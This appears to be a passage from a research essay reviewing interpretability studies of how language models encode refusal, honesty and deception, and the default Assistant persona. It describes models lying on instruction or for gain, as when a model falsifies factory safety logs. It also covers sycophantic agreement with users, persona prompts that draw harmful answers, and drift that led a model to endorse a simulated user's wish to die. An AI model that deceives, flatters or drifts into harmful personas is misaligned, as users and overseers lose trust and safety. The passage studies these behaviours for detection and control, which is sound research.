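If declining is the default in Haiku for unknown facts but refusing is marked for harmful requests, the two might have separate mechanisms. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared them in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using six models: versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 before and after extra training on both kinds of refusal. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one set, each prompt asks for a phone number. All six models declined to give the number of a character in a novel for lack of knowledge, and that of a private individual in the user's building for safety. They answered the requests for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

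For each kind of refusal, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the answered prompts from the average for the refused ones. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the answerable prompts, though the effect was small in Gemma.

The matched prompts may account for some of this overlap. In both cases, the instructions for writing answerable prompts favoured public institutions and official contact points, so the shared direction could partly represent the difference between a particular person and a public body.

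Son and colleagues also trained probes on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other:

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on knowledge refusals | Accuracy on safety refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | 0.95–0.96 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Safety refusals | 0.80–0.86 | 0.82–0.86 |

A probe trained on safety refusals works almost as well on knowledge refusals, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals does little better than guessing on safety refusals, where guessing would score 0.5. The same pattern appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B.

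This asymmetry is between two kinds of refusal, and doesn't show whether refusing or answering is marked. Both kinds might share a refusal signal, while knowledge refusals also have a strong signal for invented names. A probe trained on safety refusals would then have to use the shared signal, so it would work on both kinds. A probe trained on knowledge refusals could rely on the signal for invented names, which safety refusals lack, so it might not work on them. This pattern could hold even if all the answered prompts had a feature for answering, so the transfer results cannot rule out such a feature.

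Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing, then specifies the reason in its last layers. They split the direction for each kind of refusal into a part common to both kinds and a part specific to one. In the last layer, the common part promotes words such as "sorry", and the difference between the two kinds separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

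But the split can't show whether each kind of refusal has its own feature. The researchers scaled both directions to length 1 and used the line halfway between them as the common part, so the remainders are equal and opposite by construction. If only knowledge refusals had an extra signal, the calculation would still give safety refusals a "specific" part of the same size. Subtracting two averages likewise can't show which side of a contrast is marked.

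Refusals may not all share one mechanism. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that a single direction is enough to steer safety refusals, but even five dimensions don't reliably capture refusal in more general contexts.

Even when two kinds of refusal share an output signal, its default could differ between them. Features for harm could switch the signal on, while for factual questions it could already be on unless the model recognises the subject. Nobody seems to have tested whether Haiku's two circuits share a signal in this way. If they do, the same refusal feature would be marked in one contrast and the default in the other.

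## Is honesty represented as the absence of deception?

Telling a chat model to lie changes its activations much more than telling it to be honest, so deception seems to be marked, at least when someone asks for it. Honesty may still have its own features, because a model's willingness to correct a user seems to depend on a signal that researchers can remove. Deception probably has several features, since the signals for different kinds of lies overlap only partly.

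### Truth and honesty

Truth is a property of a statement, and honesty is a property of how a speaker behaves. Someone who sincerely believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest but wrong. If the same person tells a tourist that the capital is Canberra to mislead them, they are lying even though the statement is true. A model could encode the two properties differently, for example with truth as an axis with two meaningful ends and dishonesty as a feature that is absent from honest speech.

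In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) define a lie as an assertion the model believes to be false. They take the model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. By this definition, "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model knows the answer and honest if it doesn't.

Most experiments vary truth and honesty together. A model that follows an instruction to lie about a known fact says something false, so the difference in means between its lies and its honest answers mixes falsehood, dishonesty and the effect of the instruction. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built datasets that separate truth from such confounders, and found that many existing lie probes track whether the model was following its instructions, or how likely its response was. In ordinary use, honest answers usually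 follow instructions and are likely responses, so a feature that looks like honesty may only represent one of these properties.

### Honest, neutral and deceptive instructions

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, made the most direct comparison of honesty and deception with a neutral condition. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false. In the truthful prompt, they told the model it was an honest assistant and should assess the statement correctly. In the deceptive prompt, they told it that it was dishonest and should assess the statement incorrectly. In the neutral prompt, they called it an AI assistant and asked for an assessment, without mentioning honesty or correctness.

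The table shows how often the models gave the correct label, for simple affirmative statements and for a more varied collection called CommonClaim.

| Prompt | Llama, simple | Gemma, simple | Llama, CommonClaim | Gemma, CommonClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 97% | 98% | 77% | 79% |
| Neutral | 97% | 98% | 76% | 78% |
| Deceptive | 10% | 16% | 30% | 43% |

Long and colleagues took the activation at the last token before the answer and used existing SAEs to break it down into latents. The SAEs had about 128,000 latents per layer for Llama and 16,384 for Gemma. For each prompt, the researchers averaged every latent over the dataset. They compared these averages between prompts by distance, cosine similarity, and the share of active latents that two prompts had in common.

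In Llama, the truthful and neutral averages had a cosine similarity above 0.95 and shared more than 80% of their active latents at every layer. The deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16. The shift was largest at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma, and it appeared on both CommonClaim and the simple statements.

One would expect this pattern if deception were marked and honesty were the default. But the neutral prompt already produced honest answers, as the table shows, so the resemblance can't settle whether honesty has features of its own. The result does show that telling the model to be honest adds little to what it already does. Stating the default doesn't seem to make it marked here, whereas Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that it does with "white".

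The two honest conditions could also differ despite the similarity. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.95 still differ by almost a third of their length.

Individual latents give better evidence about whether honesty has a feature. In layer 16 of Llama, one of the two latents that responded most to the change of instruction was active almost only under truthful prompts. A latent in layer 32 showed the opposite pattern, activating for deceptive prompts. The layer 16 latent could be part of an active default if it is also on under the neutral prompt. If it is on only when the prompt asks for honesty, it may represent the words "honest" or "correctly". The layer 32 latent is ambiguous too, because an SAE can learn a latent that is active in the rare cases where a common feature is absent.

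Long and colleagues did not remove any of these latents, so it is unclear whether the models use them. The labels are also based on the instruction the model received, not on its answer. Gemma still classified 43% of the CommonClaim statements correctly when told to deceive, so its "deceptive" average includes many correct answers.

### Removing the parts that support a lie or an objection

If deception is added to an otherwise honest model, removing it should make the model tell the truth. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Can LLMs Lie?*. When they told the model to lie about the capital of Australia, its intermediate layers were already predicting "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the few formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply. Disabling some of the processing at these tokens, roughly in the first half of the network,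 often made the model tell the truth. They did not find the same use of these tokens when the model was answering truthfully.

They also searched for the attention heads whose removal reduced lying the most. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero reduced its rate of false answers to about its error rate when it isn't trying to lie. They had chosen questions on which that error rate was low.

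This fits a one-sided contrast in which lying is marked, but some of the removed parts may only have carried the instruction to lie. Huan and colleagues found that the formatting tokens draw information from words such as "lie" and "deceive" around layers 11 and 12. A model that fails to register the instruction will answer truthfully regardless of how it encodes honesty. The same problem affects *Rift* (2026), which reports that in three small models, a score for internal conflict was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high for instructed lies as for honest answers to the same questions. Padding the honest prompts to the same length made no difference, but the padding contained no instruction to lie.

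Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found a case in which honest behaviour depends on an added signal. In 12 models from five companies, many of the attention heads that responded most to a user's mistake also responded most to false statements that nobody was defending. Setting these shared heads to zero in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy (here, agreement with a user's false belief) from 28% to 81%, but barely changed the model's accuracy at judging separate statements (69% before, 70% after). In Gemma 2 27B, removing a single direction raised sycophancy from 10.5% to 100%.

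By the removal test, these models therefore agree by default once a user has stated a view, and objecting is marked. This is consistent with Huan and colleagues' result, because their model received a question or an instruction, with no user opinion to agree with. The default for honesty could depend on context, just as Haiku declines by default only in a chat.

However, the signal that Pandey removed seems to represent that a statement is wrong, which concerns truth rather than honesty. A model could use this signal to be honest or to deceive, since it has to register an error either to correct it or to repeat it knowingly. Many of the same heads were among the most responsive when a model was told to lie. Gemma 2 2B could still judge separate statements after the removal, so these heads can't be its only source of information about truth.

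### Why unstable does not mean marked

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found another asymmetry: small disturbances overturn deceptive choices more easily than honest ones. They gave models, including versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3, dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the manager would mean losing a raise. The models had to choose between an honest and a deceptive option, either immediately or after reasoning in writing.

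The models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to choose immediately. Reasoning before choosing generally made them more honest. The researchers then paraphrased the dilemmas, sampled new reasoning for the same dilemma, and added random noise to the activations. In each case, deceptive choices changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

Honest choices are more stable under resampling partly because they are more common. Suppose a model has the same 80% chance of choosing honestly in every dilemma. A second sample would then reverse about 80% of its deceptive choices but only about 20% of its honest ones.

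Yuan and colleagues also tested the shape of the regions in activation space that correspond to honest and deceptive choices. They took pairs of reasoning texts that ended in the same choice and moved gradually from the final activation of one to that of the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the choice stayed the same along all 192 paths between honest endpoints, but along only 161 of the 192 between deceptive ones. In Qwen3 4B, the two kinds of path differed only with added noise. At the highest noise level, the choice stayed the same on 90% of honest paths and 85% of deceptive ones.

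The researchers conclude that deception occupies narrower regions, so a disturbance is more likely to push the model out of them. But stability depends on how far an activation is from the boundary between two choices, not on which choice is marked by having a property of its own. In the following example, two opposite encodings are equally stable. The signal is a single number, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 disturbs it.

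| | Deception is marked | Honesty is marked |
|---|---|---|
| Signal for a typical honest choice | 0 | 1.2 |
| Signal for a typical deceptive choice | 1.2 | 0 |
| Rule | Deceive if the signal is above 1 | Be honest if the signal is above 0.2 |
| Honest choices overturned by noise | 2% | 2% |
| Deceptive choices overturned by noise | 34% | 34% |

In both columns, a typical honest choice is 1 unit from the boundary and a typical deceptive one is 0.2 units from it, so noise can't be used to distinguish the encodings. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a related objection to a study that treated models' lopsided errors in a reasoning task as a sign of a hidden aim to deceive. It argues that the errors could also come from an asymmetry in the models' representations or from their limited ability.

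Yuan and colleagues' task also measures what a model recommends. A model that tells a user to accept undeserved credit may be giving its honest opinion, so the deceptive regions in this study may have little to do with the model's own lies.

They also found that activations in Gemma 3 12B varied more across deceptive choices than across honest ones. Pairs of deceptive choices had an average cosine similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.94 for honest pairs. We would expect this if models reached deceptive choices through several marked features rather than one.

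### Lying on request and lying for a reason

In most studies, researchers tell a model to lie, but a model that deceives someone in ordinary use usually does so without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The prompts for instructed deception gave the model a fact and told it to answer honestly, fabricate or omit information. The prompts for spontaneous deception gave it a fact and a reason to hide that fact. In one of these, the model had to compile a factory's safety logs, and reporting an injury would lead to fines.

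In each setting, Luikham computed a direction as the difference in means between deceptive and honest responses. The instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission over the response tokens, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. At the last prompt token, the similarities were only 0.05 and 0.01. The two kinds of deception therefore resemble each other mainly once the model is writing its response. Their shared component could represent deception, but it could also represent false or incomplete text.

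Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed responses with 98% accuracy. The best probe trained on instructed responses reached 89% on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous responses. Probes that were trained on instructed responses and also classified the type of deception did much worse on spontaneous responses. They correctly classified only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions, but over 99% of honest responses. These probes largely classified responses as honest when the signs of instructed deception were missing.

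Steering transferred better from instructed to spontaneous deception than in the other direction, at least for fabrication. A judge model scored the amount of fabrication in each response from 0 to 100.

| Prompts | No steering | Instructed direction added | Spontaneous direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous setting | 6 | 85 | 46 |
| Instructed setting, told to be honest | 0 | 78 | 22 |

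Subtracting the directions also reduced deception. When the prompt told the model to fabricate, subtracting the instructed direction lowered the score from 93 to 7, and subtracting the spontaneous one lowered it to 38. As with refusal, it could be possible to raise and lower deception this way whether or not honesty had a feature of its own.

Luikham's control for spontaneous fabrication suggests that some of these lies are also unstable. In the few scenarios where the model had fabricated an answer, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of the responses honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86% honest. But subtracting random directions of the same size, which removes nothing specific to deception, still made 35% honest.

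### Truth as an axis with two ends

Evidence about truth itself fits a two-sided or graded contrast better than a one-sided one, although it doesn't settle the question. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) defines three states. A statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, false if that knowledge gives its negation enough support, and neither true nor false if neither has enough support.

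For example, suppose both thresholds are 0.8. A statement with a probability of 0.95 counts as true, one with a probability of 0.05 counts as false, and one with a probability of 0.5 counts as neither. Falsehood is therefore more than a lack of support, because the statement at 0.5 also lacks enough support to count as true. This corresponds to the linguists' distinction between a minus-interpretation and a zero-interpretation. But these are definitions, and a model could encode truth differently. Most experiments compare only true and false statements, so they can't show where a statement of unknown truth would fall.

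Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* whether a model has one direction for truth or many. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and descriptions of ethical or unethical acts. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

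Probes trained on any one of these kinds generally worked on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model abandoned its original answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In "expectation-inverted" lies, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected a false statement, so the researchers counted a true statement as the lie.

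The inverted case separates truth from honesty. A probe that tracked only truth would rank almost every pair the wrong way round and score near 0, while one that tracked only honesty in this sense would score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably. The instruction to pretend may have changed how the model represents the truth of its statements.

The sycophancy result seems to conflict with Pandey's finding that probes for sycophancy transferred to false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models. But Pandey compared prompts where the user was right with prompts where the user was wrong, before the model had answered, so those probes could succeed by detecting a false statement. Ying and colleagues' probes had to detect a change in the model's own behaviour, because they compared responses where the model gave in with responses where it kept its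 answer.

Chat training seems to widen this gap. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

### One mark of deception or several

A probe trained on all of Ying and colleagues' datasets performed well on each of them, including the two kinds of lie that other probes missed. So at least one general direction separates honest from dishonest examples. After removing several such directions, the researchers still found others that worked for one kind of example but were close to chance on the rest. They conclude that both general and specific directions exist.

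The general direction may not be a mark the model uses, because a probe can combine several specific signals into one direction. In Llama 8B, steering along most of the specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly weakened it.

Other results also suggest that deception has several marks. Huan and colleagues could separate white lies from malicious ones, and lies of omission from direct falsehoods. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised performance by 0.108 on a measure equivalent to AUROC, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. The larger figure is an upper limit, because the researchers matched probes to types after seeing the results. If deception has several marks, honesty could be the absence of all of them, much as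 "harmless" could be the absence of every mark for harm.

Some lies may have no mark of deception. Al Zami and colleagues studied cases in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replied "I do not know the answer." In 78 of them the reply was a lie, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer. In the other 112 it had not. They tried to separate the lies from the honest denials using directions that distinguish deceptive characters from honest ones. The three main directions scored between 0.71 and 0.72, while random directions scored as high as 0.73.

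A direction for knowledge did better. The researchers found it by comparing questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It scored 0.79 in Llama and 0.84 in Mistral, where random directions reached 0.76. It barely beat random directions in Qwen and did not beat them in Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so differences in topic may have raised the scores.

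Llama and Mistral may represent a false denial of knowledge as a combination of two ordinary features, one for knowing the answer and one for saying that the answer is unknown. An honest denial would have only the second feature, and neither denial would need a feature for honesty or deception.

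## Is the default Assistant persona an absence of character?

The default Assistant seems to have features of its own, so it is more than an absence of character. In one small model, many of these features stay active when the model plays another character, and additional features become active too. But the Assistant's plain way of speaking may be only the absence of those additional features.

### An empty slot or a character

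Chat models learn to write replies for an AI assistant, but the label "AI assistant" leaves much of the character open. In the essay *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers never properly defined this character. In a comment on the essay, nostalgebraist adds that nearly all the noticeable qualities of today's assistants come either from early human choices or from models filling in details that nobody specified. Another comment compares writing the assistant's replies to co-writing a dialogue in which your character is an alien called a xyzzy. You know about its planet and its usual sayings, but not what it thinks of video games, so you invent something and build on it.

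On the other view, the Assistant is a character with fairly definite traits. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. The paper cites earlier work in which features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa were commonly active in conversations with an assistant. It also warns that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, so researchers may be overestimating how much of the Assistant comes from pretraining.

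Both views treat the Assistant as a character that the model writes, but they differ mainly on how far training determines what the character is like. One reader of *the void* objected that post-training exerts far more pressure than anything in the pretraining text. Another replied that many different characters would behave well during post-training, so the pressure doesn't determine which one the model ends up with.

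A poorly specified character can still be present inside the network, because the model could fill in the missing details and represent them with active features. A model could also have a very detailed Assistant whose traits are built into its weights, with no persona signal in its activations. But the empty-slot view suggests two patterns to look for. If the model is undecided among all the characters who might be speaking, its default activation should be close to the average of those characters' activations. If the Assistant is what remains when no character is called for, every character the model plays should have a signal that the Assistant lacks.

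### Where the Assistant lies among other characters

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the default persona with 275 other roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and oracle, in three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Each role had five system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before the conversation. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The questions were meant to draw different answers from different characters, for example about people who take credit for others' work. For the default persona, the models answered the same questions without a system prompt and with four prompts such as "Respond as yourself".

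Another model classified each answer as fully playing the role, partly playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the response tokens at a middle layer, separately for full and partial role-play. Dropping roles with too few suitable answers left 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

They then used principal component analysis. The first component is the direction along which a set of points varies most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. In ordinary chat responses, the components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects topic, syntax and the like.

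The first component was very similar in all three models. It had characters such as the bard and the ghost at one end, and the evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. Lu and colleagues measured the default Assistant's position on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 are the most extreme roles. On the first component, the default was as little as 0.03 from an end. On the other nine components they checked, it was 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end.

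The Assistant is therefore not a blend of all the characters, because a blend would not be at the end of any component. Its position in the middle on the other nine components is less informative. Only a few roles can be near the end of a component, so a typical role is probably in the middle on most of them too.

We would also expect the Assistant to sit at the edge if it were an absence of role-play. Each column in the table below is a different hypothesis about what the first component measures. The numbers are illustrative.

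| | Strength of an Assistant feature | Strength of a role-play signal |
|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant | 1 | 0 |
| Consultant | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ghost | 0 | 1 |

The default is at one end in both columns, with the consultant nearby. Either hypothesis could also explain why the models usually kept calling themselves AI when asked to play roles close to the Assistant.

*Generalist* was among the roles closest to the default Assistant in all three models, as one might expect of a character that lacks a speciality. But the closest traits differed between models, and included calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and educational for Qwen, and patient and diplomatic for Llama. These differences are harder to explain if the default is an absence of character, although the traits could describe how each model writes even if no feature encodes its persona.

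### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average default activation minus the average activation for fully played roles. At the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 with the first component. A difference in means cannot show which side is marked, so the axis could be a feature of the Assistant or a general "playing a role" signal with its sign reversed.

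To test the effects of steering, the researchers gave the models 50 roles from the Assistant end and asked questions such as "What is your name?" Without steering, Qwen, playing a debugger, said its name was Qwen. When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama also invented human identities, while Gemma more often invented nonhuman ones. With the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose.

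Another test used 1,100 prompts that give a model a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. These drew harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful responses much less common. In some models, refusals rose only slightly because the models mostly gave harmless answers instead.

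As with refusal, either encoding could produce these results. The theatrical prose suggests that the far end has some content of its own. But the strongest steering may push activations well beyond those of any role the models played, so the prose could also result from unnatural activations.

Base models are a better test because they have not had the training that makes the Assistant the default. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions, which then completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the models speak more often as supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious or spiritual purpose. It also made them more likely to complete "I would describe myself as" with traits such as friendly, kind and helpful.

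Steering towards the Assistant favoured helpful speakers, which suggests that the Assistant end of the axis already has content before post-training. If the axis were only a reversed role-play signal, steering should have made the speakers less theatrical without favouring helpful ones. The result fits the economy argument's prediction that a base model has a feature for assistant-like text, and the possibility that chat training keeps this feature and switches it on. However, part of the rise in helpful professions is automatic, because when fewer completions mention a spiritual purpose, the other kinds make up a larger share.

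The researchers also ran the role-played answers from Gemma's chat version through the base version and repeated the analysis. The role vectors from the two versions had cosine similarities above 0.99. This shows that the base model can distinguish the characters, but some of the similarity is expected because both versions were processing the same text. The comparison also can't show which character either model defaults to.

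Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights probably encode some aspects of the Assistant without representing them explicitly in activations. Those aspects would be defaults encoded as the absence of a feature, and steering along the axis would not reveal them.

### Drift and capping

Models can leave the Assistant persona without anyone asking them to. Lu and colleagues had other models simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The three chat models stayed in the Assistant's usual range when helping with coding and writing, but drifted much further along the axis in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

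A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message. A statistical model based only on the content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. Requests for practical instructions or technical explanations kept models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe what it is like to be an AI moved them away.

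Coding does not always keep a model in character, though. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in long coding-agent sessions across a panel of 23 models from 10 organisations. Some models changed almost immediately, others changed after tens of steps, and one barely changed.

To test whether distance from the Assistant leads to harm, Lu and colleagues had Qwen play one of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful question. The further the first response was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. We can therefore use the axis to tell that a model is playing a character other than the Assistant, but not which one, which is the difficulty Bybee raises about categories with more than two members.

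The researchers also developed a way to prevent drift, which they call activation capping. It sets a minimum value for the activation's component along the axis and leaves higher values alone:

h′ = h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum. With τ = 4, a component of 1 becomes 4, while a component of 6 stays at 6. The best minimum was close to the component's average value in default responses. The method therefore uses the default as its reference point, whereas ablation would set the component to zero.

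Lu and colleagues applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping also helped in conversations that had drifted. In one, Llama originally endorsed a simulated user's wish to die, but with capping it treated the messages as signs of serious distress.

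Capping is useful whichever side is marked, because raising a low component could either restore an Assistant feature or cancel a role-play signal. A shift along the axis may have little to do with the behaviour that accompanies it. In *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect trust and cooperation, four fine-tuned models had all moved away from the Assistant, but capping the axis barely changed the behaviour under study.

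### The Assistant in other languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions. The default was further from the English Assistant's end in languages with less text on the web, and in all 30 languages other than English it fell below the English minimum for capping. If the Assistant were only the absence of a role-play signal, the default should have about the same position in every language, because the signal is missing in all of them.

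This could mean that the English Assistant has a feature that is weaker in the other languages. But changing the language also changes activations for reasons unrelated to persona, and some of that change could lie along the English axis. A fairer comparison would measure each language's default against neutral text in the same language.

The axes also differed between languages, with cosine similarity to the English axis ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate extractions in Swahili agreed at 0.886, so sampling noise alone probably doesn't explain the difference from English. The default and the played roles were closer together in languages with less text, which could come from a weaker Assistant or from weaker role-play. Weaker role-play is plausible because the model fully played its role in only 38% of responses in the languages with the least text, compared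 with 82% in those with the most.

Yoo and colleagues also estimated which words each axis would make the model more likely to produce. In 26 languages the best match for the Assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies", while Chinese literary terms dominated the other end. These results suggest that both ends have content, but they don't establish it, because some word always ranks first. If the axis were purely a literary signal with its sign reversed, the least literary words would rank highest, and "policies" could well be one of them.

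Telling a model to act as its default seems to have made little difference here, which eases the earlier worry that such instructions could change the default. Lu and colleagues used them for most of their default responses, while Yoo and colleagues used none. The two English axes still had a cosine similarity of 0.964, about as high as between two runs of Yoo and colleagues' method.

### Features that remain during role-play

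The most direct evidence comes from *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which used an SAE to look for individual features in a small chat model, Gemma 3 4B. The model answered emotional messages as the default Assistant, answered them as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote stories on request. The researchers selected latents whose activity differed between these three settings, steered the model with each one, and had another model describe the effects.

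Of the 529 latents that passed the filters, 15 made other speakers more like the Assistant. Some gave a character one of the Assistant's habits, such as offering help or validating the user's feelings. Others made the character describe itself as an AI, or brought in the Assistant to comment on the role instead of playing it.

On average, the latents for the Assistant's habits were active in 82% of Assistant samples and 57% of role-play samples. The latent for validating feelings was active in almost every sample of both kinds. These latents were hardly active for characters in stories. A role-played character is therefore somewhat like the word *lioness*, which adds an ending to *lion*, although the character keeps only part of the Assistant.

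Danilov and colleagues also found two latents that may act as the marked feature. They call the associated state "Immersive Simulation Mode". The table shows how often each latent was active at least once in a sample.

| | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Requested story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active mainly when a role or story begins | 8% | 100% | 98% | 91% | 97% | 100% |
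| Latent active while a character speaks | 4% | 100% | 45% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Strengthening these latents made the text more literary and the characters more vivid. Suppressing them brought back the Assistant's manner, so the model seemed to be an assistant attempting a role. The second latent was active least often for the teacher, whose style was most like the Assistant's.

The researchers found no latent that gave other speakers the Assistant's style and nothing else. They conclude that the style is the absence of immersion, which would make it a default encoded as an absence, even though the Assistant's habits and identity have features. But their filters discarded latents that were about equally active in every setting. They would have removed a feature tied to the chat format, like those Lindsey and colleagues found in every dialogue. The search could therefore have missed the Assistant's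 most permanent features, including any for its style.

The suppression experiments pushed latents in the negative direction by twice their highest observed value, so the model may have responded to an opposite signal rather than to the latents' absence. This is less of a concern because much weaker steering still moved activations from the characters towards the Assistant. Suppressing some of the Assistant's latents also made text more narrative, though these effects were less pronounced. This is consistent with the Assistant being the default but also having features of its own.

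Immersion may also help explain drift. The second latent was active in 23% of the Assistant samples where the user expressed stress and 16% of those where the user expressed anger. In some emotional samples, the Assistant adopted a theatrical style with stage directions. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features, but it drifted into immersion over several turns, whereas Gemma did so immediately. Some drift could therefore come from adding a feature, even if the Assistant's own features remain.

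A short case study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows that an added persona can override what a model would otherwise do. The researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It answered correctly when told it was a graduate student or given no persona.

In the attribution graph, "preschool student" activated features for young children, then features for speaking as a child, which strengthened "I don't know". A feature for hard problems also contributed, but it was active for the graduate student too, so difficulty alone did not make Haiku decline. As the preschooler, Haiku could still give the square root of 25, for which the hard-problem feature was inactive. Strengthening a single feature for the child persona made Haiku say it was five years old, when it would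 normally say it was Claude.

This is what we would expect if the persona is marked. Some of the active features represented the Assistant role-playing on instruction, which suggests that the model still represented the Assistant while playing the child. The case also shows that the same behaviour can be a default in one context and marked in another. Haiku declines by default when it doesn't recognise a name, but here an added persona made it decline a question it could answer. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary, and it comes from a single graph, which would omit any Assistant features that the persona had suppressed.

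### Opposite traits

Characters also differ in traits such as hostility and patience, and each of these opposites seems to have content of its own. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted directions from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for four pairs of opposites: evil and nurturing, callous and supportive, hostile and patient, and arrogant and diplomatic. They obtained each direction by comparing instructions to show a trait with instructions not to. A judge model then scored steered responses for hostility, emotional attunement and coherence.

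The two directions in each pair had roughly opposite effects. Pushing replies towards antisocial traits raised hostility, and pushing them towards prosocial traits raised emotional attunement. If hostility were a marked feature and patience were just its absence, pushing an ordinary polite reply towards patience should have had little effect, because there would be no hostility to remove.

Zhong and Li argue that the symmetry was not built in, because they extracted each direction separately. But the instructions could partly explain it. If the instructions against being evil asked for kindness, and those against being nurturing asked for cruelty, the two directions would compare much the same groups in opposite order. The result would then be as consistent with a single graded axis as with two separate features. In either case, the default would be somewhere between the ends, so "no hostility"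 would not be the bottom of the scale.

Zhong and Li also compared the Assistant Axis with the refusal direction and with a direction for a compliant persona. The axis was nearly at right angles to both. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen, and with the compliant persona it was 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Being the Assistant is therefore mostly separate from refusing or complying in these models. Even if the default persona has features of its own, that would not imply that answering requests does too.

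## When fine-tuning makes a model misaligned, does it add features or remove them?

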